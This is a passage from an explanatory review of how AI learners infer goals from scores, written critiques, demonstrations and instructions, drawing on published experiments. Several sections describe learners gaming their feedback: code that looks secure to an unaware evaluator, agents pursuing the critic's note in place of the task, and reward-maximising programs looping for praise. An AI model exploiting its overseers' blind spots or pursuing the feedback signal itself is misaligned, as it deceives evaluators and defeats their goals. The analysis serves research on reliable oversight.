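In practice, a learner would have to estimate the evaluator's beliefs. If there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the estimate cause only small errors in the inferred return. If there is ambiguity, a learner can behave worse than under the standard method even when it knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues give an example where some return functions that fit the comparisons lead to this worse behaviour. They suggest that a learner could act conservatively in such cases, much as Lazzati and Metelli's learner does.

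### Modelling what the evaluator notices

People don't form probabilities over every possible sequence of states, and nobody could write such a belief down for a real computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, the higher-level properties a person cares about. The return is a weighted sum of the features that are actually present, and the evaluator's feedback applies the same weights to the features she believes are present. In the robot hand example, a learner given her belief that the hand was holding the ball would attribute her approval to grasping, not to hovering in front of the ball.

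They mostly assume that the evaluator gives a numerical score, and cover comparisons in an appendix. Scores can be just as ambiguous as comparisons, since a person who misses a problem can't take it into account in either.

For example, suppose an evaluator scores several pieces of code, one of which works but has a security vulnerability she doesn't notice. Her scores would be the same whether she hated vulnerabilities or liked them, so a learner might infer that she wants more of them. Now suppose she also scores a working piece of code with a vulnerability she does notice. To her, the two pieces differ only in the vulnerability, so the difference between their scores shows how much she minds it, provided the learner knows which vulnerability she missed.

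More generally, her comparisons provide enough information if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of the combinations she believes she sees. Lang and Forré call such a belief model *complete*. A person can misjudge many cases and still provide enough information, but she has to notice each kind of problem at least sometimes.

They also relax the requirement that the learner know her beliefs exactly. The learner can instead use a model that *covers* the true one, meaning a model that can represent every combination of goals and feedback that the true one can. If the covering model is also complete, any goal in it that fits her feedback gives the right return.

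They illustrate this with a hand and a button on a grid of two rows and two columns. The evaluator looks from below, so she can see which column each is in but not which row. She can tell that a press missed if the hand and button are in different columns, but not whether it hit or missed if they are in the same column. The learner can infer the value of a miss from the presses she saw miss, and use it to work out the value of a hit. But this works only if the learner assumes that rotating or mirroring the scene doesn't change what a press is worth. Without that assumption, a miss in one row could be worth 1 point and its mirror image −1, and the two would cancel out in everything she sees.

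For real systems, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a capable AI model as the features. A second version of the model would stand in for the evaluator. It might be prompted to think like her or taken from an earlier stage of training, so that it misses the same things she does. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and didn't test it.

### Would a demonstration or an instruction help?

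Neither paper tests demonstrations or instructions from a badly informed person, and Lang and Forré leave other kinds of feedback to future work. Both papers' models do suggest where demonstrations and instructions might help.

Suppose the evaluator demonstrates a grasp by steering the robot hand while watching through the same camera. She may close its fingers in front of the ball and think she has succeeded, so the recording would contain the same mistake. But she'd probably find out when she lifted the hand and the ball stayed where it was. Training on her comparisons favours any position that fools her, whereas she isn't searching for such positions when she demonstrates. A demonstration therefore seems less likely to exploit what she can't see.

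A demonstration is less helpful if the demonstrator doesn't know that a problem exists. Someone who can't recognise security vulnerabilities will probably write some into her own code, and a learner could think they were intentional. If the demonstrator installs CUDA without discarding error messages, the learner can't tell whether she objects to hiding them or never thought of it.

Instructions have a clearer advantage over scores when an evaluator sees only part of what happened. She can ask for code without vulnerabilities even if she couldn't find one herself, and she can ask the assistant never to hide errors without knowing how it might do so. In Lang and Forré's terms, the instruction would give the learner information about the weight of a feature that her scores never reflected. The learner would need to know from another source what a vulnerability is, but it is reasonable to assume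 that a current language model does.

But instructions can also rest on false beliefs. If the log shows no errors, she might assume that CUDA is installed and tell the assistant to run a program that needs it. And if developers train the assistant to follow her instructions by having her judge the results, the training will reward code that looks secure to her, even though she asked for code that is secure.

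## Written critiques against scores

Suppose someone has to guess a safe's three-digit code, and the owner responds to each guess. There are 1,000 possible codes. If the owner says only "yes" or "no", a guesser who never repeats a code needs about 500 guesses on average. If the owner writes down which positions are wrong, ten guesses are always enough. The guesser starts with 000, keeps each digit that is right and raises the others by one. For the code 472, the guesses are 000, 111, 222, 332, 442, 452, 462 and 472.

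The critique is faster because it carries more information. Picking one code out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The owner's first "yes" or "no" supplies only 0.011 bits on average, because it is almost certain to be "no". The first list of wrong positions supplies 1.4 bits.

Suppose someone is guessing the three-digit code to a safe, and the owner answers each guess with either a yes-or-no score or a written critique. The score is as clear as the critique. A "yes" leaves only one possible code, so a guesser who finally hears it knows as much about the code as one who has read eight critiques. The critique is easier to misread, because "The first digit is wrong" could mean that the other two are right or that the owner stopped checking after the first mistake. The guesser can't tell from either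 kind of feedback whether the goal is to open the safe or to get a note that lists no mistakes.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, argue that scores are ambiguous as well as uninformative. Two critics might both give 0.8, one to an answer that is correct but repetitive and the other to an answer that is compact but full of typos. A single score is ambiguous in this way, but a learner with enough scores on varied answers could often work out how much repetition and typos matter, which means that much of the critique's advantage here is again speed.

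### A theory of learning from critiques

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) generalises the guessing game. In each round, a learner chooses an action and receives feedback in words. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. The learner does well if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

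A *hypothesis* is a text that describes the problem fully enough to determine the reward and feedback for every action. "The code is 472", together with the rules of the game, is one hypothesis. The learner can work out the rewards each hypothesis implies, but it doesn't know which one is true.

A *verifier* checks a hypothesis η against the feedback o on an action a and returns a loss ℓ(a, o, η), which is 0 if the hypothesis fits the feedback and at most 1 if it doesn't. Suppose the guess is 222 and the owner writes that the first and second digits are wrong. The hypotheses 472 and 352 both have a loss of 0, which means only that the feedback hasn't contradicted them. The hypothesis 272 has a loss of 1/3, because it disagrees with the critique about one of the three positions.

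The *transfer eluder dimension* measures how long a learner can remain unsure about rewards. An action is uncertain if two hypotheses fit all the earlier feedback but predict different rewards for it. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action is uncertain given the feedback on those before it.

The formal definition allows a tolerance ε. An action a is *dependent* on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

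Σᵢ (E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − ℓmin(aᵢ)) ≤ ε²

also satisfies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε. Here O is the feedback that aᵢ would receive if η′ were true, and ℓmin(aᵢ) is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis has on that feedback. If some pair breaks the rule, a is *independent*. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which each action is independent of the ones before it, for some tolerance of at least ε.

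With no tolerance, the longest such sequence for the safe has 999 guesses under yes-or-no feedback and 25 under critiques. The critique sequence is longer than ten guesses because its guesser is inefficient and changes one digit at a time.

Xu and colleagues apply the measure to a learner that must find a hidden solution of L steps, with S options for each step. The table gives the order of magnitude of the dimension, with two examples.

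| Feedback on each attempt | Dimension | 3 steps, 10 options | 10 steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | Sᴸ | 1,000 | 10 billion |
| Which step is the first mistake | S × L | 30 | 100 |
| The first mistake and its correction | L | 3 | 10 |
| The whole correct solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Learning from reward gets exponentially harder as the number of steps grows, while learning from the position of the first mistake gets harder only in proportion to the number of steps. The demonstration in the last row does better than every critique. But this problem has only one correct solution, so the learner, unlike the robot with the rug, doesn't have to work out why the demonstrator chose it.

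### When a critique is at least as informative as a score

A long critique can still be less useful than a score. If a teacher corrects only the spelling of an essay, but the grade depends on the argument, the student could read corrections forever without finding out what earns a good grade. Xu and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition they call *discriminative* feedback. For some constant C, any true hypothesis η, any rival η′ and any action a,

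|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)|² ≤ C · E[ℓ(a, O, η′) − ℓmin(a)]

where O is now the feedback that η produces. In other words, if the rival predicts the wrong reward for an action, the feedback on that action must count against it, and the more wrong the prediction is, the more it must count. Xu and colleagues prove that under this condition the transfer eluder dimension, with the loss multiplied by C, is no larger than the corresponding dimension for learning from reward.

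Feedback can be very useful without meeting the condition. An owner who writes the code on a note solves the problem at once, even if the note contains no information about the rewards for other actions. In such cases the dimension can be infinite although the task is trivial, so a large dimension doesn't prove that a problem is hard.

The paper also gives a learning algorithm, HELiX, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback well enough. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest reward under any single hypothesis. HELiX can therefore act without resolving ambiguities that don't affect which action is best. Its regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, apart from factors that depend on the number of hypotheses and the logarithm of T.

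Xu and colleagues also built an approximate version in which a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposes the hypotheses and scores the actions. This version earned more reward in the games Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model did when it reasoned to a single hypothesis and action.

### Training language models on critiques

The usual baseline that learns from scores alone is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to the same question and training makes those that score above average more likely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with scores alone and found that it still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. They then asked it to revise its failed answers using critiques. When the critique said only that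 the answer was incorrect, the model solved 7% of these questions, and adding the correct final answer didn't help. With step-by-step critiques, it solved 55%.

The training method Critique-GRPO uses critiques when all of a model's first answers to a question are wrong. The model revises its answers, then trains on the original answers and some of the revisions. Every answer still receives a score of 1 or 0.

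Critique-GRPO beat the best score-only method by an average of 4.4 percentage points over eight reasoning tests. A version whose critiques consisted only of "correct" or "incorrect" achieved 2.0 points of that gain, so almost half didn't depend on detailed criticism. Zhang and colleagues also added the method's parts one at a time. Adding critiques and one random revision per question raised the average by 0.6 points, while giving more weight to unfamiliar wording in successful revisions raised it by 3.1. The critiques seem to have helped mainly by leading the model to answers it wouldn't otherwise have tried.

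*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses critiques to decide which words in an answer deserve credit or blame. Its critic learned from GPT-4o examples to write a critique and then mark the good and bad passages in the answer. Each word in a good passage gets +1, each word in a bad one gets −1 and the rest get 0. In one example, a bracket-matching program checked the wrong thing. Standard reinforcement learning scored the whole program −2 and didn't fix the error, whereas the critic marked the faulty line and training corrected it.

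Text2Grad did better than standard reinforcement learning at summarizing, writing programs and answering general questions. The written reasoning mattered a great deal. When GPT-4o marked passages without first explaining its judgment, the trained model averaged 59.2% on four coding tests, down from 61.1% before training.

Luo and colleagues keep the critique as text. A model writes answers, a second model criticises them, and the first model then learns to produce each answer from the question and its critique. To get a good answer later, the user puts a favourable critique in front of the question. The model learned what the critiques meant. On one set of maths problems, it got 68.5% right after a favourable critique and 17.1% after an unfavourable one. After a further round of training, with new critiques of the answers it gave after favourable ones, it matched GRPO. Luo and colleagues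 still used scores to choose which critiques counted as favourable.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods that use written critiques in training so that the model's first answer is good without one. One method trains the model to give its revised answer on the first attempt. The other adds the task of predicting the critique. Both made large gains on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and smaller gains on maths. On one maths test, GRPO reached 52.6% and the two new methods reached 54.8% and 56.7%. The first method did much worse when Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with "correct" or "incorrect".

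| Method | What training does with the critique | Test | Best result from scores alone | Result with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-GRPO | Uses it to obtain revisions, then scores them | Eight reasoning tests | 42.7% | 47.1% |
| Text2Grad | Turns it into a score for each word | Four coding tests | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | Puts it in front of the question | Five maths tests | 38.4% | 38.7% |
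| Song and colleagues' first method | Uses the revision as the target for the first attempt | Liar puzzles | 37.3% | 80.2% |
| Song and colleagues' second method | Trains the model to predict it | Liar puzzles | 37.3% | 88.0% |

The rows come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The critic was also often a stronger model than the learner. Song and colleagues used a 235-billion-parameter critic to teach an 8-billion-parameter model, which may have learned from the critiques how to solve the problems. That can't fully explain the gains, because Zhang and colleagues got nearly as large a gain when a model criticised its own answers.

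Most of these tests also had a clear goal from the start, such as a correct answer or a working program. Their results are good evidence that critiques help a model reach a known goal, but weaker evidence that critiques help it find out what someone wants.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this work by combining outside critiques with what a model can learn from its other attempts at the same question. It also applies the idea to tasks without a checkable answer, where clarity matters more.

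### Does the learner read the critique as the critic meant it?

Xu and colleagues assume that the learner's hypotheses include the true one and that the verifier interprets critiques correctly on average, so it can make occasional errors but not systematic ones. The verifier serves as a grounding function because it connects the owner's words to the hypotheses they rule out. If the average error can be as large as Δ, their bound on regret gains a term of order √Δ that grows with the number of rounds.

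Some misreadings become apparent from later critiques. Suppose the code is 472, and the owner counts positions from the left but the guesser counts from the right. When the owner says that the first and second digits of 222 are wrong, the guesser keeps the leftmost 2 and tries 233. The owner then says that all three digits are wrong, and no code fits both answers if positions are counted from the right. Other misreadings can go unnoticed. Suppose an owner calls a report "too long" because it repeats itself, and the writer cuts useful detail instead. If the owner doesn't know about the missing detail, the complaints stop, and both readings fit everything the owner has said.

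The theory also doesn't resolve whether the goal is the message itself or what the message refers to. Suppose an agent is meant to open a safe, and a critic writes notes on its attempts. The hypothesis that the reward lies in the critic's note predicts the same critiques as the intended hypothesis, that the reward lies in the open safe, so the verifier can't distinguish them.

Many training methods also discard part of the critique before the model learns from it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges methods by how much they compress the critique, from training on the full text to reducing it to a single preference score. Song and colleagues criticise methods like Text2Grad for turning the words back into the kind of numbers that reinforcement learning already uses. That criticism seems too strong, because a number attached to one faulty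 line gives the learner much more information than a number for the whole program. But the number doesn't record why the line was faulted, so a −1 could mean either "this is slow" or "this is unsafe".

Imitating a revision also loses the reason for it. If an assistant removes a joke after a critique, the revised answer doesn't show whether the joke was offensive or just too long. The learner has to infer the reason, as it does with any other demonstration.

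### Wrong, vague and flattering critiques

A critique can mislead a learner even when a score for the same attempt would be correct. Suppose a three-digit code is 472 and a guesser tries 222. The code's owner correctly answers "no" but mistakenly adds that the third digit is wrong. A guesser who trusts this rules out all 100 codes ending in 2, including 472.

Training can tolerate many bad critiques if something else checks the result. Only about 60% of the step-by-step critiques in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment were valid, yet those critiques led to by far the most successful revisions. Scoring each revision separately probably limits the harm from a misleading critique. Text2Grad has less protection because it uses its critic's marks as the reward. On general questions, only 46% of the words its critic marked as bad had also been marked bad by GPT-4o, although human annotators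 judged 82% of the annotations accurate.

Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow even incorrect critiques. They also note that self-criticism works badly when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer.

Vague critiques can still help, depending on how they are used in training. Luo and colleagues compared precise reviews with the kind of casual comments users write, such as a user saying they are unsure about the logic but happy with the final number. The average maths score was 27.0% before training, 32.8% after training on the casual comments and 35.3% after training on the reviews. When they instead trained a model to write such brief critiques itself, its maths average fell to 9.1%.

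Flattery is harmless but useless if the critic praises everything, because the praise then rules out no hypotheses. It is more dangerous when the critic praises the wrong answers more often. Luo and colleagues show that their ideal model gives each answer o to a question x the probability

π(o | x, praise) ∝ π₀(o | x) · P(praise | x, o)

where π₀ is the original model. Suppose the original model gives a polished wrong answer and a clumsy right one equally often, and the critic praises them 80% and 40% of the time. After training, a request for a praiseworthy answer produces the wrong one two-thirds of the time. The same policy also maximises an ordinary scalar reward, the logarithm of the probability of praise, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The method therefore assumes that critics are not deceptive, and a critic who is honestly mistaken could cause the same problem.

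Luo and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their own training. Some favourable critiques praised answers for being concise, so the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for conciseness and shortened them further. This made training unstable until they removed the comments about length.

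## People teaching people by showing, telling and rewarding

People also teach each other with demonstrations, instructions and rewards. In experiments on this, researchers choose what the teacher has to convey, so they can check exactly what the learner understood. But the two people usually speak the same language, and the learner knows that the teacher is trying to help, so some of what works between people may fail with a machine.

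### Why telling works better for complicated rules

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired 416 people online as teachers and learners in a collecting game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a character around a screen with five objects clustered in each corner, collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones. Each object was worth +1 or −1 according to a hidden rule about its colour (blue or pink), shape (square or triangle) and fill (solid or hollow). Only the teacher could see the values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent the learner chat messages or replayed the level while the learner watched.

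The researchers varied the rule's *Boolean complexity*, which is roughly the length of the shortest logical formula that expresses it:

- **Complexity 1:** one feature decides. For example, blue objects are good.
- **Complexity 4:** two features decide together. For example, solid pink objects and hollow blue objects are good.
- **Complexity 6:** all three features matter.

After the last round, learners said what each of the eight kinds of object was worth. Those who had received messages gave more correct answers than those who had received demonstrations, and their advantage grew with the complexity of the rule. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model imply that messages multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the simplest rules, 2.3 for the intermediate ones and 3.6 for the hardest.

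A demonstration leaves the learner more to infer than a message does. With eight kinds of object, each good or bad, there are 256 possible rules. If the teacher collects solid pink squares, solid pink triangles and hollow blue squares, the learner knows that those three kinds are good, but 32 rules still fit. The message "solid pink and hollow blue are good" leaves only one rule, provided the learner takes everything else to be bad. More demonstrations would rule out more rules, but learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one. For example, someone who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles might conclude that all triangles are good. The evidence for this tendency was fairly weak. Teachers struggled to convey the hardest rules with either demonstrations or messages.

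Sumers and colleagues suspected that language did better because words can name features, whereas a demonstration has to use particular objects. They tested this on another 568 people by hiding the colours, shapes and fills from some of the teachers, who saw only which objects were good and where they were. These teachers could still write messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative". They wrote more than the other teachers, but their learners learned much less. Even when the rule was simple, these learners scored lower than those who watched demonstrations.

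Hiding the features made little difference to demonstrations. In 75% of the replays, the teacher got the highest possible score, which required only the values. At intermediate complexity, these teachers found the game easy, but their learners found it hard. In pairs that used messages, teachers and learners agreed about the difficulty.

The game's rules are easy to put into words because they are logical combinations of features that have common names. People often teach dance, sport and medical procedures by demonstration, even though those fields have large vocabularies of their own.

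### When teacher and learner see different things

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), an earlier paper with almost the same title, used a finer scale of values, with objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles were good, squares were bad and triangles were worth nothing, and the colour determined how good or bad a circle or square was. Some teachers saw the values and the learner's screen side by side, while others saw only the values. For comparison, some people played alone.

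| Who played | Average score |
|---|---|
| One person who could see the values | 168 |
| A learner with demonstrations from a teacher who saw only the values | 105 |
| A learner with messages from a teacher who saw both screens | 100 |
| A learner with demonstrations from a teacher who saw both screens | 98 |
| A learner with messages from a teacher who saw only the values | 59 |
| One person who could see only colours and shapes | 59 |

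Messages from a teacher who couldn't see the colours and shapes were no better than having no teacher. When the teacher could see both screens, messages and demonstrations worked equally well, but people learned different things from them. Judging by the objects they collected, learners who watched demonstrations better understood that circles are good in general. Only learners with messages from a fully informed teacher gave the best colour of circle the right amount of extra weight. A teacher who collects three circles for 18 points doesn't show that two of them were worth 8 and one was worth 2. But many teachers who wrote messages described the best objects straight away and mentioned the worthless triangles late or never.

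The advantage of language in these games therefore depends on both people taking the words to refer to the same objects. A robot may group the things in a living room differently from its owner, in which case a demonstration could be safer. Demonstrations also need common ground, but less of it. The learner in the game could see which objects the teacher collected and could reasonably assume that the teacher was trying to collect good ones.

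### Demonstrating in order to teach

Most demonstrators in these games played as they would have for themselves. But Ho, Littman and colleagues found in *Showing versus Doing* (2016) that people can also choose a demonstration for what it reveals. In their first experiment, people moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the other group's bonus depended on how well a partner would do after watching them.

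Suppose the goal is in the top right corner and another possible goal is in the bottom right. Someone who goes right and then up seems to be heading for the wrong goal for the first half of the journey, while going up first makes the destination clearer. For the two goals where the route mattered in this way, people who were demonstrating the task took the clearer route in an average of 1.8 out of 3 rounds, compared with 1.1 for people who were only doing it.

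The second experiment used a grid of coloured tiles. White tiles were always safe, but orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or make the person lose 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. A short route over white tiles fits all eight, so it completes the task well but doesn't show which other colours are safe. People who were demonstrating the task went out of their way to step on safe colours, and some moved back and forth between them. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.4 times, compared with 0.1 times for people only doing the task.

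Ho and colleagues model a teacher who chooses the trajectory j for the reward function R with probability

P(j | R) ∝ P_learner(R | j)^α

where P_learner(R | j) is the probability the learner would give to R after watching j, if the learner took the teacher to be just doing the task. With a large α, the teacher nearly always picks the trajectory that makes R most probable to the learner.

They then gave the recorded routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. It recovered the true reward function better from people who were showing the task, even though it assumed that they were only doing it. A machine can get this benefit without recognising that someone is teaching it, as long as the person anticipates what the machine will be unsure about.

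The demonstrators in the collecting games rarely chose such revealing moves, even in the 2020 version, where their own score didn't count. They had only eight seconds per demonstration, which left little time for detours. Demonstrations might compare better with messages if teachers had more time or knew which rules their learners still considered possible.

### Rewards as messages

Suppose a dog owner wants her dog to walk along a path to the house without entering the garden, and gives it a biscuit for every step towards the house. A dog that takes a biscuit to mean "that was right" will learn the route, but one that only wants biscuits should keep stepping back and forth and never enter the house.

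Suppose a forward step earns 1 point, a backward step loses 0.5 and the house is four steps away. Walking straight there earns 4 points. Each extra step back and forward adds 0.5, so a learner that maximises its total has a reason to delay arriving. The owner could remove this loop by rewarding only the arrival, or by making a backward step lose as many points as a forward step earns, which is a form of potential shaping.

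Ho, Cushman and colleagues call such a loop a *positive reward cycle*. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), they used these loops to test what people mean by rewards. A teacher who uses rewards as incentives should avoid creating the loops, but one who uses rewards to point out correct steps has no reason to.

In the first experiment, each person watched 24 virtual dogs take one step each on a grid of nine tiles, and responded to each step on a scale that ran from a mild shock, through scolding, no response and praise, to a few treats. Of 39 people, 36 gave feedback with at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of steps that a dog could repeat for a net reward. If a loop mixed rewards with punishments, the researchers relied on that person's judgement of whether a dog would find it worthwhile. Another 80 people used either a purely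 physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) or a purely verbal one. Positive reward cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal one, so people apparently use even shocks and biscuits to communicate.

People meant different things by their rewards. Fifteen of the 39 people in the first experiment broadly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 tended to reward any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction. So a learner that knows a reward is a message may still not know whether it means "that was the right move" or "you are allowed to be there". Under the second meaning, the dog could wander along the path all day instead of going to the house, as the first meaning requires.

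The researchers then had people train six learning programs in three experiments with 180 participants each. In two experiments the program appeared as a dog, and in the third as a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. Four programs were designed to maximise the feedback. The other two treated it as evidence about which policy the teacher had in mind and updated the probability of each policy, much as Jeon and colleagues' robot does for reward functions. One of these two started with 2,592 equally likely policies. If teachers never made mistakes, praise for going up from the first tile would rule out the half that go right from there.

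People taught all six programs to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as evidence learned to finish the task reliably. The others tended to walk up and down collecting rewards. The better a program was at maximising reward, the less successfully people trained it. Teachers didn't respond by cutting the rewards for intermediate steps. However, simulated teachers who used rewards as incentives could train all six programs.

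This is a case of message–referent ambiguity. The teachers meant their feedback to be about the route, but four of the programs pursued the feedback itself. They could do this just by walking in a way that kept their teachers rewarding them, without interfering with the signal as the agent in Cohen's magic-box argument does.

Once rewards stop, a learner that reads them as messages also behaves differently from one that only tries to earn them. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, give the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student still writes that way after the mentor stops reading his work, because he has come to find such sentences satisfying. A student who wrote them only to earn praise would have no reason to continue.

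These experiments are good evidence about how people give rewards, but weaker evidence about how learners respond to them, because no real dogs or children took part. The strategy people used also depends heavily on the learner assuming that someone is trying to teach it, an assumption that standard reinforcement learning doesn't make. Combined with MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people rate behaviour relative to what they expect, the results suggest that people who give a numerical reward are usually condensing a comment on the behaviour into a number. A program that simply adds up these numbers uses them in a way the person didn't intend.

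### Instructions and descriptions

A speaker can convey a goal in at least two ways. They can give an *instruction*, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", or a *description* of what is valuable, such as "green mushrooms are good", which leaves the choice to the listener. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked when a helpful speaker should use each.

The task is a *contextual bandit*, in which an agent repeatedly picks one option from a set and its choice doesn't affect which options it gets next. The options are mushrooms, and a mushroom's value is the sum of a number for its colour (green +2, red 0, blue −2) and a number for its texture (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1). Each set, called a patch, contains three different mushrooms out of nine kinds, so 84 patches are possible.

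A guide who knows the values can see the first patch and says one thing to a tourist. The tourist then picks a mushroom there and in H − 1 further patches that the guide can't see. H is the guide's *horizon*. At H = 1 the guide directs the tourist's only choice, and as H grows the tourist acts more independently. The usefulness of an utterance u is

U(u) = (1/H) · U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_future(u)

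where U_present is the value the tourist can expect in the visible patch and U_future is the average over all possible patches.

Suppose the visible patch holds a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a spotted blue one (−1). The next patch holds a spotted green mushroom (3), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). The tourist takes everything literally. If an instruction names a mushroom that isn't there, the tourist picks at random. If given a description, the tourist picks the mushroom that looks best based on it, breaking ties at random.

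| What the guide says | Visible patch | Next patch | Average of all 84 patches | U at H = 2 | U at H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| "Green is +2" | 0 | 3 | 1.29 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The instruction works best in the visible patch but fails in the next, which has no spotted red mushroom, so the tourist has to guess. "Green is +2" is useless in the visible patch, which contains nothing green, but it identifies the best mushroom in the next. The guide should give the instruction if the tourist visits one patch, warn about blue if the tourist visits two, and recommend green if the tourist visits four. Sumers and colleagues found the same progression in their simulations. Instructions also become more useful as patches get larger, because a single feature is less likely to identify the best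 mushroom.

In their experiment, 99 people each guided 28 tourists who were visiting one, two or four patches. The guides chose from menus of instructions and descriptions. They preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the rest, as the model predicts.

A listener can learn more from an instruction by working out why the speaker gave it. An earlier workshop paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, treats an utterance as something a speaker chose because it would lead to good behaviour, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a written reward. The listener can then infer the values and the speaker's horizon. "Take the spotted red one" suggests a short horizon, so the listener should be careful about applying it elsewhere.

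Sumers and colleagues used the experiment's 2,772 utterances to compare listeners by the average value of the mushrooms they would then pick across all patches. Perfect choices would average 1.75.

| How the listener interprets the utterance | Average value |
|---|---|
| Literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes that every speaker has a horizon of 1 | 0.83 |
| Assumes that every speaker has a horizon of 4 | 0.91 |
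| Knows the horizon the researchers had set | 0.93 |
| Infers the horizon from the utterance | 0.94 |

Almost all of the improvement came from instructions. The listener that inferred the horizon gained 0.42 on the average instruction but lost 0.07 on the average description. The loss may be due to the model's assumption that speakers will exaggerate when that leads to better choices, but real guides almost always told the truth, even when exaggerating would have been more useful.

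Instructions left the goal more ambiguous than descriptions did, and the listener could resolve some of that ambiguity only if it had a good model of a helpful speaker. Descriptions worked well even when the listener took them literally, but the listener had to know what "blue" and "spotted" refer to. The researchers had built that knowledge into the program.

The contrast between instructions and descriptions is sharper in this game than in ordinary speech. The game's instructions named a single kind of mushroom, whereas an everyday instruction like "Tidy up, but leave anything we're in the middle of" applies to many rooms and also gives some information about what the owner values. The descriptions also contained numbers. "Blue is −2" attaches a scalar to a feature, much like the descriptions in Metz and colleagues' simulations.

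### Agents that start without a common language

People in these experiments already share thousands of words, so some of language's advantage could come from those words rather than from the channel itself. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) removed the shared words by training pairs of neural networks from scratch. The teacher network had access to the value of each colour and shape, and the student network had to pick the best of three objects. In one condition, the teacher sent up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80 that had no meaning before training. In the other, it sent two examples of a choice among three objects.

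With three colours and three shapes, demonstrations taught the student more than symbols did about combinations of values that the pair had not met in training. With four or more of each, symbols did better, and their advantage grew as colours and shapes were added. Yu and colleagues suggest that the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of general facts, such as "red is good", that a teacher might need to convey. This fits the results with people, although people's demonstrations never clearly beat messages when the teacher could see the relevant features.

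Symbols also worked better than demonstrations when the teacher was poorly trained. When the networks had trained on only 5% of the possible combinations of values, students who received demonstrations did no better than chance, while those who received symbols did much better. In one such run, the teacher used just two different messages. Two messages are too few to give the value of every colour and shape, so the teacher must have conveyed something more general, perhaps which features tend to be good.

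These networks could start without a common language, but they needed a way to develop one. The researchers trained each teacher and student together over 128,000 games and adjusted both according to the reward from the student's choices, so the symbols got their meaning from a scalar reward. Both networks also had the same objective, so training did not reward the teacher for misleading the student, and neither network had to infer the other's goal.

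## Language models given ambiguous tasks

The networks that Yu and colleagues trained had to develop their own symbols before one could teach the other. Language models start with a far richer vocabulary, learned from text that people wrote. During pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and to do this well it has to learn how people use words. It can learn, for example, that a family with a half-finished jigsaw might be "in the middle of" it.

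But a model with only this training has no particular tendency to do what people ask. Given the sentence "Tidy up, but leave anything we're in the middle of", it might add "she said, reaching for her coat", because a novel might continue that way.

### How a model learns to follow instructions

OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, is the best-known early example of the training that adds this tendency. Hired labellers wrote good responses to various prompts, and OpenAI trained its earlier model GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers then ranked several responses to the same prompt. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that the reward model scored highly. A version with 1.3 billion parameters presumably contained much less knowledge than the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, but it had learned how to respond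 to requests, and labellers preferred its responses.

Current models still depend on both pre-training and later feedback. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, lists alignment improvements ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Brown and Young also include training on example outputs among the typical stages for a frontier model.

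How a language model interprets an instruction depends on the demonstrations, comparisons and scores that other people provided during training. For example, if every demonstration answered a vague request immediately, the model may have learned to guess what the user meant instead of asking.

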